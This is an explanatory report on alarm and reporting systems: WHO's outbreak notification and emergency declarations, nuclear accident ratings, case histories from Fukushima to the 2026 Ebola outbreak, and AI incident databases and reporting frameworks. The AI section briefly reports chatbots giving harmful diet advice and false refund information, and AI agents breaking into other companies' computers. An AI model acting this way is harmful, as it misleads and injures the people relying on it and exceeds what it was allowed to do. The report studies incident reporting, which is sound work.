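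Officials must send a notification if they answer yes to any two of the questions, a rule the Assembly kept when it amended the annex in 2024. If they answer yes to fewer than two, they wait and reassess when they learn more.

None of the four questions has a numerical threshold. An official who is reluctant to notify can interpret "serious" and "significant" narrowly, much as with "radiological safety significance" in the nuclear Convention. After a consultation in 2008, WHO issued guidance with practice cases, which PAHO distributes to national authorities, but a ministry still has to use its judgement. The two-out-of-four rule limits the effect of a self-serving judgement, because an official who wants to avoid notifying has to defend at least three negative answers.

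The second question, whether an event is unusual or unexpected, is probably the most useful for a new disease, since doctors can recognise that a cluster is strange long before they know how dangerous it is. Of the events linked to Europe that WHO shared with national contact points from 2007 to 2022, about 88 per cent counted as unusual or unexpected and about 66 per cent as serious. The fourth question, whether there is a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions, is odd in a health instrument because the answer depends on how other governments are likely to behave. A mild outbreak can become notifiable partly because neighbouring countries might overreact to it.

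### A fictional outbreak

Orlo is an invented river port. On a Monday its clinic reports seven dock workers with fever and numb hands, a combination its doctors have never seen. Tests for the usual infections are negative. All seven men work in one warehouse and are recovering. The regional office confirms the cases and sends the report to the capital, where officials go through the questions on Tuesday.

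The impact isn't serious so far, but the event is plainly unusual. The men may have breathed in something from a cargo, and nothing suggests that they can infect anyone else. Travel or trade restrictions are unlikely, because nobody outside Orlo has heard of the illness. Only one of the four answers is yes, so the ministry doesn't have to notify WHO. It should still consult WHO, because it lacks the information to judge the risk of international spread with any confidence.

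By Friday, two of the workers' children are ill, although neither has been near the warehouse. A barge pilot who has returned to his home country downstream is also ill. The illness now seems to pass between people and may already have crossed a border, so officials change their answer to the third question, on the risk of international spread, to yes. They finish their reassessment at noon and must notify WHO by noon on Saturday, even though no one has died and the cause is still unknown.

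The minister might prefer to wait because of the port's grain exports. But the country downstream should, if practicable, tell WHO about the pilot within 24 hours, and a local newspaper may run a story about the children. WHO can ask the ministry about either report, and the ministry then has 24 hours to answer. If a laboratory had found a new subtype of influenza in even one dock worker on Monday, the ministry would have had to notify WHO without asking any of the four questions.

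### Declaring an international emergency

WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), and most notified events never lead to a declaration. A PHEIC is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response.

Suppose the Orlo illness has reached four countries. The Director-General first consults the governments concerned on whether it is an emergency. If they agree that it is, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee which measures to recommend. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the process continues without their consent, and the committee advises on whether there is an emergency.

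The Director-General picks the committee from a standing roster of experts, taking into account the disease and geographical balance. At least one member should be an expert nominated by an affected state. Affected states may present their case to the committee, but they may not have the meeting postponed to prepare. The committee only advises. The Director-General makes the final decision, and has to weigh the committee's advice, information from the affected states, the Annex 2 questions, the scientific evidence, and the risks of harm to health, spread of the disease and disruption to traffic.

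Leaving the decision to one person, the Director-General, avoids the delay of a vote among governments, some of which would be voting on their own outbreaks. It also exposes the Director-General to pressure from states whose money and cooperation WHO needs. The main safeguard is that the Director-General must send all parties the committee's views and the names of its members, and later make them public.

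A declaration comes with temporary recommendations. These may advise countries to screen departing travellers, trace contacts, isolate patients or, in an extreme case, refuse entry to people from affected areas. They can also advise against any special measures. The recommendations are not binding and expire after three months unless extended. The Director-General can extend them by up to three months at a time, but not past the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration.

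The procedure is still in use. allAfrica's *WHO Assembly Opens Under Shadow of Ebola, Hantavirus and Funding Cuts* reported a declaration over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, made one day before the Assembly met in May 2026.

### From raw signal to verified event

The right to use unofficial reports is of little use unless someone can find the important ones. Since 2017, WHO and its partners have built a platform to help find them, called Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS). More than 110 member states and about 30 organisations and networks use it, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*, a repost of WHO's announcement of a new version in October 2025.

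According to WHO, EIOS takes in hundreds of thousands of articles a day from tens of thousands of public websites. Software sorts them into hundreds of themes and extracts details such as place names. An analyst can then call up, for example, all the articles about unexplained fevers in one province and decide which deserve a closer look.

WHO now publishes weekly totals for its analysts' digital event-based surveillance. Its figures for a week in June 2026 and for the week ending 5 July show that little of the material passes each stage.

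| Stage | 15–21 June | 29 June–5 July |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signals screened | 666,000 | 672,000 |
| Signals chosen for detailed assessment | 36 | 14 |
| Signals left after removing duplicates | 33 | 13 |
| Signals escalated for action | 23 | 8 |
| New events verified | 4 | 2 |
| Disease Outbreak News notices published | 1 | 2 |

Analysts chose about one signal in 18,500 for detailed assessment in the first of these weeks, and one in 48,000 in the second. The rows don't follow a single set of events, because a state may confirm in July something analysts spotted in June. The weekly totals are also too small for a platform that takes in hundreds of thousands of articles a day, so WHO either filters articles before this count or counts signals differently from articles.

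The 13 separate signals in the later week included cholera, mpox and an undiagnosed disease in Africa, a falsified medical product in the Americas, a suspected poisoning in South-East Asia and a tropical cyclone. The old Regulations would not have covered several of these.

From June to October 2023, South Korea's disease control agency tested EIOS by screening nearly 100,000 media articles, and found 425 events. According to the EIOS Newsletter, the agency identified eight of these an average of 20 days before official postings. That is less than 2 per cent, so the platform probably gave no comparable head start for most events. A 20-day lead on even one dangerous outbreak could justify screening many articles, but the newsletter does not describe any of the eight as such an outbreak, and its publishers have an interest in presenting the platform well. The newsletter also calls for more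 sources and better coverage of languages, the latter having been part of the problem in 2002.

### Sending people: GOARN

A state that has confirmed an outbreak may not have enough specialists to deal with it. WHO set up the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) in 2000 to find them. Its members include public health institutes, laboratories, universities and aid organisations. When a country asks for help or accepts an offer, WHO tells the members which skills the country needs, they propose staff, and WHO sends a team. An outbreak like the one at Orlo might need an epidemiologist to trace contacts, a toxicologist to check the cargo and a laboratory abroad to test samples.

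WHO used its Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) during SARS to send specialists to affected countries. Heymann and Rodier argued from that experience that the world needs an international safety net as long as some national systems remain weak. The network also improves WHO's information, since teams on the ground learn things that aren't available online. Because these teams go only where the government agrees to receive them, GOARN can help an overwhelmed ministry but cannot investigate one that is hiding something.

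### The bargain behind the Regulations

A government that reports an outbreak can lose tourists, export orders and flights within days, often before anyone knows whether the disease is dangerous. Under the old rules, it could avoid those losses by keeping quiet. The 2005 Regulations make this harder because WHO may now act on information the state did not supply. In return, the Regulations limit how other parties may treat the reporting state. Their stated purpose includes avoiding "unnecessary interference with international traffic and trade".

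Article 43 contains most of those limits. A country may go further than WHO recommends, but it must base its measures on scientific principles and available evidence of risk. The measures may not restrict traffic more than a reasonable alternative that would protect health equally well. If they significantly disrupt traffic, which generally means turning away travellers or goods or holding them for more than 24 hours, the country must give WHO its reasons. For measures that WHO has not recommended, it must do so within 48 hours of starting them and review them within three months. WHO can ask the country to reconsider, and a state affected by the restrictions can request talks.

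Under the Regulations, WHO cannot lift a travel ban or fine the country that imposed it, and arbitration is available only between states that have agreed to it. The protection for countries that report outbreaks is therefore weaker than the pressure on them to report. A newspaper, a neighbouring country or an analyst with a search tool can expose an outbreak without the government's cooperation, but a country that reports one avoids travel bans only if other governments choose not to impose them. A minister deciding whether to notify WHO about Orlo would have to guess how much restraint those governments would show.

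## How the nuclear and health alarms performed, 2009 to 2026

Since 2009, one severe reactor accident and a series of epidemics have tested the nuclear and health alarms. In the most recent case, WHO declared an international emergency two days after the affected country announced its outbreak, whereas in 2014 the declaration took months. The weeks before anyone recognises an outbreak have been harder to shorten, and several governments that reported promptly lost trade and travel as a result.

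### Fukushima and the late Level 7

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power to the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant on Japan's east coast. Fuel melted in three reactors over the next few days, and hydrogen explosions tore open several reactor buildings. Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, provisionally rated the accident at Level 4 on INES on 12 March, Level 5 on 18 March and Level 7, the same level as Chernobyl, on 12 April.

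Residents did not have to wait for the rating. On the evening of 12 March the government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave, although Level 4 means an accident with only local consequences. France's nuclear safety authority made its own judgement and publicly put the accident at Level 6 on 15 March. A day later the United States told its citizens to stay 80 kilometres away.

A Level 5 rating can be based on fuel damage, which engineers could infer once a reactor had gone without cooling. A Level 7 rating requires an estimate of how much radioactive material was released, and the disaster had disabled much of the equipment that would have measured it. Officials had to estimate the release from radiation readings around the region and a model of the winds. The regulator had also rated three reactors separately, each at Level 5, so no single rating covered the whole plant until April.

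On 12 April the regulator estimated that 130,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 6,100 of caesium-137 had escaped into the air, a total of about 370,000 in iodine-131 equivalent. Another government body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, put the total at 630,000. The threshold for Level 7 is about 50,000, so even the lower estimate could have been seven times too high without changing the rating. Most of the release had taken place in March, so the regulator could probably have announced a provisional Level 7 weeks sooner if it had been willing to publish a rough figure.

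The delay misled the public twice. In March the low rating made the government seem to be playing down the accident, and in April the jump to Level 7 suggested that the reactors were getting worse, although releases had fallen steeply. Also in early April, the plant's operator discharged thousands of tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the sea, and South Korea protested that nobody had warned it.

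Critics also faulted the IAEA for passing on Japanese figures with little analysis. Its member states responded in September 2011 with an action plan. It asked the agency to explain both what had happened in an emergency and what might happen next, and to review how countries used INES. The agency published new guidance on the scale in 2014. In 2012, Japan replaced its regulator, which had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, with an independent one.

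In a smaller event in late September and October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal from spent nuclear fuel. French scientists traced it to somewhere between the Volga and the Urals and estimated a release of 100 to 300 terabecquerels. The IAEA asked its members for information, and none reported an accident that could explain the readings. Russia denied that its Mayak reprocessing plant was the source. The doses in Europe were harmless, so a state could argue that the Convention did not require a report, but other countries had again learned of a release from their own detectors instead of a notification.

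### Influenza and Ebola in West Africa

The health alarm worked quickly on its first use. Mexico told WHO's regional office about an unusual respiratory outbreak on 12 April 2009, and the Director-General declared the first PHEIC, over a new H1N1 influenza virus, on 25 April. Several countries then banned Mexican pork, which does not transmit the virus, and some stopped flights. The pandemic was milder than many experts had feared, and European parliamentarians accused WHO of exaggerating it. A review committee found no misconduct, but WHO learned that raising an alarm quickly can also damage it politically.

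Five years later, the alarm over Ebola in West Africa was slow. Investigators now think the epidemic's first patient died in Guinea on 28 December 2013, according to *The geography of waiting*, an article on delays in detecting Ebola. Nobody identified the disease for twelve weeks, and by the time WHO was notified on 23 March 2014, the virus had crossed into Liberia and Sierra Leone. WHO took another 138 days to declare a PHEIC, on 8 August, after more than 900 deaths. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000 people.

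The second delay had little to do with missing information. The aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières called the outbreak unprecedented in March and out of control in June. Internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 showed senior WHO staff worrying in June that a declaration would anger the affected governments and hurt their economies.

WHO commissioned an inquiry under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain. It reported in July 2015 that WHO had lacked independent and courageous decision-making in the early months of the Ebola outbreak and had tended to rely on quiet diplomacy with governments. It also found that nearly a quarter of member states had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended, which gave the next country with an outbreak a reason not to report it. The inquiry proposed an intermediate level of alert, so that WHO could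 warn the world before a situation justified declaring a full emergency.

Fear of those bans continued to slow declarations. The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) announced another Ebola outbreak on 1 August 2018. WHO's Emergency Committee advised against declaring a PHEIC at three meetings, and in June 2019 its acting chair said that a declaration might bring restrictions that would harm the country. WHO declared a PHEIC on 17 July 2019, 350 days after the outbreak was announced and after more than 1,600 deaths. Withholding an alarm to spare a country from travel bans may be kind, but it makes the absence of an alarm a less reliable sign to other governments that the risk is low.

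### COVID-19: thirty days in January

On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice about viral pneumonia cases on the Wuhan health commission's website, and a ProMED post about the same cluster reached WHO through EIOS. WHO asked China for verification on 1 January. China replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit. Thailand reported the first case outside China on 13 January, and a week later Chinese officials confirmed that the virus was spreading between people.

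The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree. It met again on 30 January, and the Director-General declared a PHEIC that day, when there were fewer than 100 known cases and no deaths outside China.

Former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf led the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response at the request of WHO's members. Its main report, published in May 2021, found that doctors in Wuhan quickly noticed an unusual cluster of cases in December 2019. It also found that WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January 2020, and that the Regulations constrained rapid action more than they helped it. The panel wanted WHO to take a precautionary approach and assume that a new respiratory disease can spread between people until evidence shows otherwise.

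An earlier declaration would have given governments eight more days. The panel put more weight on how governments responded afterwards, and called February 2020 a lost month in which most of them waited to see how far the virus would spread. Many health ministries did little with WHO's recommendations until their hospitals began to fill. This weakens the case for judging an alarm by its speed alone.

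### What studies of many outbreaks found

Famous failures are weak evidence of whether reporting has improved in general. Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, studied 347 outbreaks that WHO announced in its Disease Outbreak News. They used WHO's reports, ProMED, GPHIN and a similar service, HealthMap, to establish when the first patient in each outbreak fell ill, when someone recognised the outbreak and when the public first heard of it.

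After an outbreak began, it took a median of 20 days for discovery, 32 for any public notice and 49 for a WHO report. Discovery took 27 days in Africa and 5 in the Western Pacific region. Discovery and public notice both became faster over the period, but public notice improved less than half as fast as discovery, and progress slowed after 2010.

Kluberg and colleagues also tested whether the 2005 Regulations had made a difference. Discovery was clearly faster after the Regulations took effect in June 2007, but when the researchers tried other years as the dividing line, the largest improvement appeared around 2005, two years before that. Countries may have been preparing for the new rules, responding to SARS, or gaining internet access. Public notice, the stage at which a government has the most to lose, showed no significant change after 2007.

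The study could not include outbreaks that governments hid successfully, because these never reached WHO's list. The researchers also had to estimate many of the dates. The study's finding that public reporting improved fits with *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* (Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues, 2012), an earlier comparison which found that government sources had become faster at announcing outbreaks.

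*Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) examined 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019, separating detection from notification to WHO.

| Year the outbreak began | Median days from first case to detection | Median days from detection to notifying WHO |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 14 | 1 |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 |
| 2019 | 4 | 4 |

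National authorities heard of outbreaks sooner but took longer to tell WHO. By 2019 the typical report took longer than the three days the Regulations allow for an urgent event. Better surveillance may have found more small events that ministries did not consider urgent, or ministries may have been reluctant to report. The data cannot show which. Only 184 of the outbreaks had the dates needed to calculate detection time. Some outbreaks that began late in 2019 may also have been discovered too late for the study to include, which would make detection that year look faster than it was.

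Moussana, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process*, studied 83 African outbreaks from 2024. About 40 per cent met the target of detection in under three days, and 73 per cent met the one-day target for notification. Notification here means telling health authorities within the country, so the figure does not show that the delay in telling WHO has ended. The health ministries supplied the data, without an outside audit.

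Several countries now use the 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one to notify the authorities and seven to complete the first response. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, a study of five countries, found medians of 6, 0 and 8 days, yet only a minority of events met all three targets. Median times can look good even when many events are handled slowly, and any one of those events could become an epidemic. A study in Thailand, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, found that half of 1,435 events in 2024 and 2025 met all three targets. For the most dangerous diseases, Thai officials notified on time in 95 per cent of events but detected only 71 per cent on time.

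### Whether preparedness scores predicted anything

Johns Hopkins University and the Nuclear Threat Initiative published the Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit in October 2019, shortly before COVID-19. It ranked 195 countries' readiness for epidemics by their laboratories, surveillance, plans and health systems. The United States came first and Britain second, but both went on to have far more COVID-19 deaths per person than many countries ranked well below them.

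A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* found no meaningful link between such scores and infection or fatality rates up to September 2021. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. Ledesma and colleagues replied in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023 that raw comparisons are biased against countries with honest death counts and older populations. After they adjusted for both, higher scores were associated with lower excess mortality, although the United States still did much worse than its score suggested. Some of the researchers had helped to produce the index, but the adjustments were reasonable.

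The scores therefore seem to measure something real about capacity, but not whether a government will use that capacity or share its findings with other countries.

### Omicron and the price of reporting

South Africa had both the capacity to detect a new variant and the willingness to report it. In November 2021 laboratories there and in Botswana noticed a coronavirus variant with unusually many mutations. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November and announced it publicly the next day. That evening Britain announced that it would stop flights from six southern African countries. On 26 November, the day WHO named the variant Omicron, the European Union and the United States announced their own travel restrictions.

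South Africa's foreign ministry objected that "excellent science should be applauded and not punished". Tourist bookings collapsed at the start of the summer season. Tulio de Oliveira, who led the sequencing work, warned that the loss of flights could leave his laboratories short of the chemicals they needed to track the variant. Dutch scientists later found Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, so the variant was already in Europe when the bans began.

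The governments that imposed the bans had some justification, because nobody yet knew how severe Omicron was and even a few days' delay would have let them give more booster doses. But the bans applied to the countries that had looked for the variant, including some with no known cases, and exempted others with undetected cases. Britain lifted its ban on 15 December and the United States on 31 December, when Omicron was spreading rapidly in both.

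A health minister who watched this could conclude that the easiest way to avoid a travel ban is to do less surveillance. The duty to maintain surveillance is hard to enforce, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a country sequenced 50 samples last month or 5,000.

### Stronger duties or better rewards

The argument for stronger duties is that a government that stays silent protects its own exports while much of the risk falls on people abroad, so it has too little reason to report unless others can compel it. China took two days to answer a request that allowed one, and faced no penalty. The Independent Panel proposed that WHO should be able to publish outbreak information immediately, without a government's approval, and send experts at short notice with a guaranteed right of access.

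Those powers would help most when a government is withholding what it knows. They would have done little to shorten the 12 weeks in which Guinea's authorities did not know the country had Ebola. Severe penalties for concealment could even make matters worse, since officials could avoid them by not ordering tests.

Advocates of rewards want countries that report outbreaks to receive money, medicines and expert help quickly enough to offset their losses. In 2017 the World Bank launched a Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, whose Ebola insurance paid out only after 250 deaths, at least 20 of them in a second country. The insurance paid the DRC nothing during its 2018–20 epidemic, which killed more than 2,000 people but barely crossed a border. A payment that depends on the death toll rewards a country for failing to contain the disease. A payment that depended on a prompt, verified report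 would better serve the advocates' purpose, though donors would have to accept paying for some false alarms.

Governments have been negotiating over another reward, a share of the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from the pathogen samples a country provides. The terms would be set out in an annex to the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025. Talks at the World Health Assembly in May 2026 again ended without a deal, the Hindustan Times reported in *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*. Developing countries want enforceable contracts with the companies that use their samples, and richer countries have resisted making these compulsory. The agreement cannot open for signature until members agree on the annex. Talks continued in September, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026). In October,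 WHO (2026) welcomed a UN political declaration on pandemics, which does not replace the annex.

Duties to report are most useful when journalists, neighbours or travellers can expose what a state has left out. Rewards for reporting matter more when the information exists only because the state paid for a laboratory, as with Omicron. The reward South Africa most obviously lacked was restraint by other governments in restricting travel, and this would have cost donors nothing. Governments are already supposed to show such restraint under Article 43, but nobody can enforce it.

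### The 2024 amendments and the American exit

WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations on 1 June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. Each state must now name an authority to carry out the Regulations at home. The amendments also set up a committee of states to support compliance and a mechanism to help poorer countries find funding. WHO did not gain the power to enter a country uninvited or to penalise one that reports late.

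The amendments also created a level above the PHEIC, the pandemic emergency. To declare one, the Director-General must find that a communicable disease has caused a PHEIC and that it meets all four of these conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so
- it exceeds, or is at high risk of exceeding, the capacity of their health systems
- it causes, or is at high risk of causing, substantial social or economic disruption
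- it requires rapid, equitable and stronger international action, involving the whole of government and society

The phrase "high risk" allows a declaration before the damage occurs, but to make one in January 2020, with fewer than 100 cases outside China, the Director-General would still have had to defend a forecast. The Stocking inquiry had asked for a lower alert level to make early warnings easier, but governments added a higher one. The new level may help distinguish a global threat from a regional one, but it does nothing about hesitation to issue the first alert.

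The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the amendments threatened American sovereignty. The text gives WHO no authority to order lockdowns or vaccinations, and its recommendations remain non-binding, so the objection is weak legally. It is stronger politically, because a formal recommendation puts pressure on a government even when nobody can enforce it.

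The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice. It had been the organisation's largest government donor, and its disease control agency had supplied many of the specialists WHO relied on in outbreaks. WHO can still learn of American outbreaks from the press, but it has lost money and routine cooperation, and other governments have seen that a powerful state can leave a reporting system when it dislikes the terms. In a review of pandemic preparedness that allAfrica carried in February 2026, WHO asked whether the world was better prepared and answered "yes and no".

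### Ebola in 2026: a fast declaration and a late discovery

The next test came within months, when an Ebola outbreak began in Ituri, a province in the north-east of the DRC. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) reconstructs the start of the outbreak from public documents. On 5 May a social media post drew attention to unexplained deaths in the Mongbwalu area, and on 8 May an official alert reached the provincial authorities. The first tests, including one for the most common Ebola species, were negative. On 14 May the national laboratory in Kinshasa found a different ebolavirus in 8 of 13 samples. The DRC declared an outbreak of the rare Bundibugyo species the next day, and Uganda confirmed an imported case.

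On 17 May the Director-General declared a PHEIC. According to WHO (2026), this was the first time a Director-General had done so before an Emergency Committee met. He had consulted both countries' health ministers, and the committee met two days later. He also judged that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency. Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026) reported that WHO advised against border closures and trade restrictions because they push travellers towards unmonitored crossings.

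| Epidemic | Likely start | First notice or public signal | PHEIC | Days from signal to PHEIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | December 2013 | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| COVID-19 | By early December 2019 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Ebola, DRC and Uganda | February 2026 | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 |

Akem and Oben counted 20 days from the earliest documented symptoms, on 24 April, to the first positive test, but the outbreak had begun earlier. In May, Kresge, Kinzelmann and Kew reported in *Ebola outbreak likely started months ago, spread undetected in Africa* that WHO officials had dated the first confirmed death to 20 April. By August, genetic sequencing had dated the start to February, according to ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026). The virus had therefore spread for at least nine weeks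 before the first public signal, much as it had in Guinea. Doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid.

Uganda had a similar experience in 2022, when it took about six weeks to detect an outbreak of another uncommon Ebola species. *The geography of waiting* notes that 26 of 43 early patients had first gone to private clinics with poor links to the national surveillance system. A stricter deadline for ministries would not have reached those clinics, but they might have raised the alarm sooner with tests that recognise the rarer species and a way for private doctors to report unusual deaths.

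The quick declaration did not make up for the lost time. The outbreak killed people faster than any earlier Ebola epidemic. In August, health authorities said that 60 to 70 per cent of new cases were in people contact tracers had not been following. By 6 October the DRC had recorded 8,728 confirmed cases and 4,205 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and a traveller who had passed through Uganda had died of the disease in Kenya.

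## Records of AI incidents and the duty to report them

When a reactor fails or a ministry confirms a dangerous outbreak, an official must report it. For years nobody had to report AI incidents, and volunteers compiled a record from newspaper articles. Legislators in the European Union, China and several American states have since passed laws requiring companies to report incidents. These laws cover few kinds of event, and some have yet to take effect.

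### Three public databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened in 2020 and took its idea from aviation, where airlines learn from one another's accidents. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), a paper by the database's founder, argued that companies kept repeating mistakes because they had no collective memory of them. Anyone can submit a case, usually with a link to a press report, and editors decide whether to include it. They accept cases of alleged harm and near harm, so an entry doesn't prove that an AI system was at fault. Cases include patrol robots that warded off homeless people and a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet.

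The AIID files all the articles about one event under a single incident number. The "more than 1,000" reports that McGregor announced in 2020 were articles, and incident numbers did not pass 1,000 until 2025. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 new incidents for 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023.

The database has several classification schemes. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts incidents by harm and separates observable injury or loss from less tangible harm. Another records the system's purpose, its technology and the technical cause of the failure, and labels each entry "known" or "potential". According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database, so a chart of AI incidents by cause covers only the labelled cases.

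AIAAIC, a repository of "AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies" that began in 2019, also takes submissions from the public. It includes only events that have become public and have caused harm or the potential for it. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor instead uses software to search the news for articles that seem to describe an AI incident or hazard and to group those about the same event. It doesn't have to wait for volunteers to submit cases, and it has thousands of entries. Its total differs from the AIID's mostly because the two collect cases differently.

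Rising totals are also hard to interpret within one database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, a 2026 paper, points out that the figures don't distinguish between AI systems becoming more harmful and becoming more widely used, and proposes estimating exposure and harm separately. If incidents doubled while hours of use tripled, the incident rate would fall by a third. The public databases lack the usage figures needed for this calculation, which companies hold.

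### What press reports miss

Collecting incidents from press reports leaves out failures that companies fix internally. It also leaves out most near misses, although the AIID and AIAAIC would accept them. This probably excludes most of the useful evidence. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that healthcare has up to 300 near misses for every event that causes harm. The proportions may be different for AI, but press reports can't establish them.

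Press coverage is also uneven between countries. Canada's outbreak-detection service, GPHIN, had this problem when it used mostly English sources. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in a language few technology reporters speak, the press may not cover it, and the country where it happened will look safer than it is.

The incidents that do reach the databases often lack an explanation. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) contrasts the AI databases with American aviation records, which specialist teams compile after extensive investigations. An AIID editor has no right to interview a company's engineers or read its logs. Wei and Heim add that most of the AIID's leading contributors come from civil society, whereas a comparable American database on dams uses material from federal programmes and the engineers who work on them.

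### The OECD's 29 criteria

In February 2025 the OECD published *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident. They cover the event and its harm, the people affected, the system, and the setting in which it operated. Governments can adopt the criteria while adapting their response to national law. The framework is a voluntary benchmark and does not require companies to report incidents.

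An ordinary case shows what such a form can record. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could claim the reduction after buying his ticket. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel. A Canadian tribunal ruled in his favour in 2024. The table shows part of a report on the case, with the OECD's criteria paraphrased.

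| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What happened? | A chatbot gave a customer false information about a refund |
| When did it happen? | November 2022 |
| What kind of harm resulted? | Financial loss |
| How severe was it? | Minor: the tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages to one person |
| Who was affected? | A consumer |
| How autonomous was the system? | It answered customers without a member of staff checking |
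| Did the system cause the harm or contribute to it? | Direct cause, though the airline said the customer should have checked a linked page |
| Did several AI systems interact? | Unknown |
| Did the data, the model or the wider system fail? | Unknown |

The last two answers would matter most to another airline with a similar chatbot. The tribunal couldn't supply them because Air Canada gave it no information about the nature of the system. A better form wouldn't much help a reporter who has only the tribunal's decision to work from.

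Sidhu and colleagues compared the OECD's framework with those of the European Commission and CSET and found that each collects different information. The Commission asks for the product's serial number and software version, which would help an inspector find it. At first it asks only what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the root cause for a final report. CSET asks for technical documentation, such as the developer's published description of the model. The OECD asks more about how people were using the system and offers categories of cause such as human error, deliberate misuse and overreliance.

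Even dates may not be comparable when analysts pool incident reports. The Commission's form includes a question about when an incident ended but does not define "ended", so one company could give the day it repaired the system and another the day the last victim was compensated.

### What nine industries do

Wei and Heim looked for guidance in American industries that already had strong reporting regimes: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They reviewed the literature on these industries and on AI governance, drew up seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ, and used them to classify a selection of systems from each industry. The dimensions are:

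- the goal, which may be to learn from failures or to hold someone accountable
- who sends reports and who receives them
- whether reports concern safety, rights or security
- how far the danger had developed, from a hazard to actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or required by law
- whether the reporter is named, known only to the recipient, or anonymous
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the report, auditing the company or taking regulatory action

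The goal of an incident reporting system affects most of the other choices about its design. Few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people are less candid when they fear punishment. Wei and Heim conclude that a government wanting both may need two systems. Aviation has several systems, some run by the regulator and others by agencies that cannot punish anyone.

Legal duties to report work best for severe harm that a company cannot easily overlook. According to one estimate, manufacturers acting under a legal duty submit 90 per cent of the reports in the American drug regulator's central database. A study of state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1 per cent. Companies may have become more careful because they knew they would have to report breaches.

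That study also shows that the effectiveness of reporting rules depends heavily on their definitions. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. Car makers exploited vaguer rules by denying that a fault was related to safety, and in one case the manufacturer later recalled cars for the same fault.

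Wei and Heim's evidence is limited to nine American cases. They chose industries for their robust reporting regimes, so the sample can't show how often such regimes fail. They also did not estimate whether the benefits of reporting for AI would exceed the costs. They focus on safety and rights, and warn that security incidents may need different procedures because a detailed report of a security flaw can help an attacker. This gap is important because AI agents have broken into other companies' computers this year.

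### How much to make compulsory

CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) proposes three ways to report incidents to one national system. Companies would have to report specified incidents, other organisations and individuals could report voluntarily under official guidelines, and the public and journalists could use a separate, simple form. CSET surveyed AI databases and laws and compared reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. It found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared, while transport investigators had established root causes. It therefore also recommends an independent board to investigate major AI incidents.

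Each reporting route would make up for a weakness in another. A customer who was harmed has no reason to hide an incident that the company may keep quiet about, but can't see the company's logs, which show what the model did. CSET's evidence for combining the routes is an analogy, because it had no example of a full hybrid system for AI to test, and it left most questions of implementation to later work.

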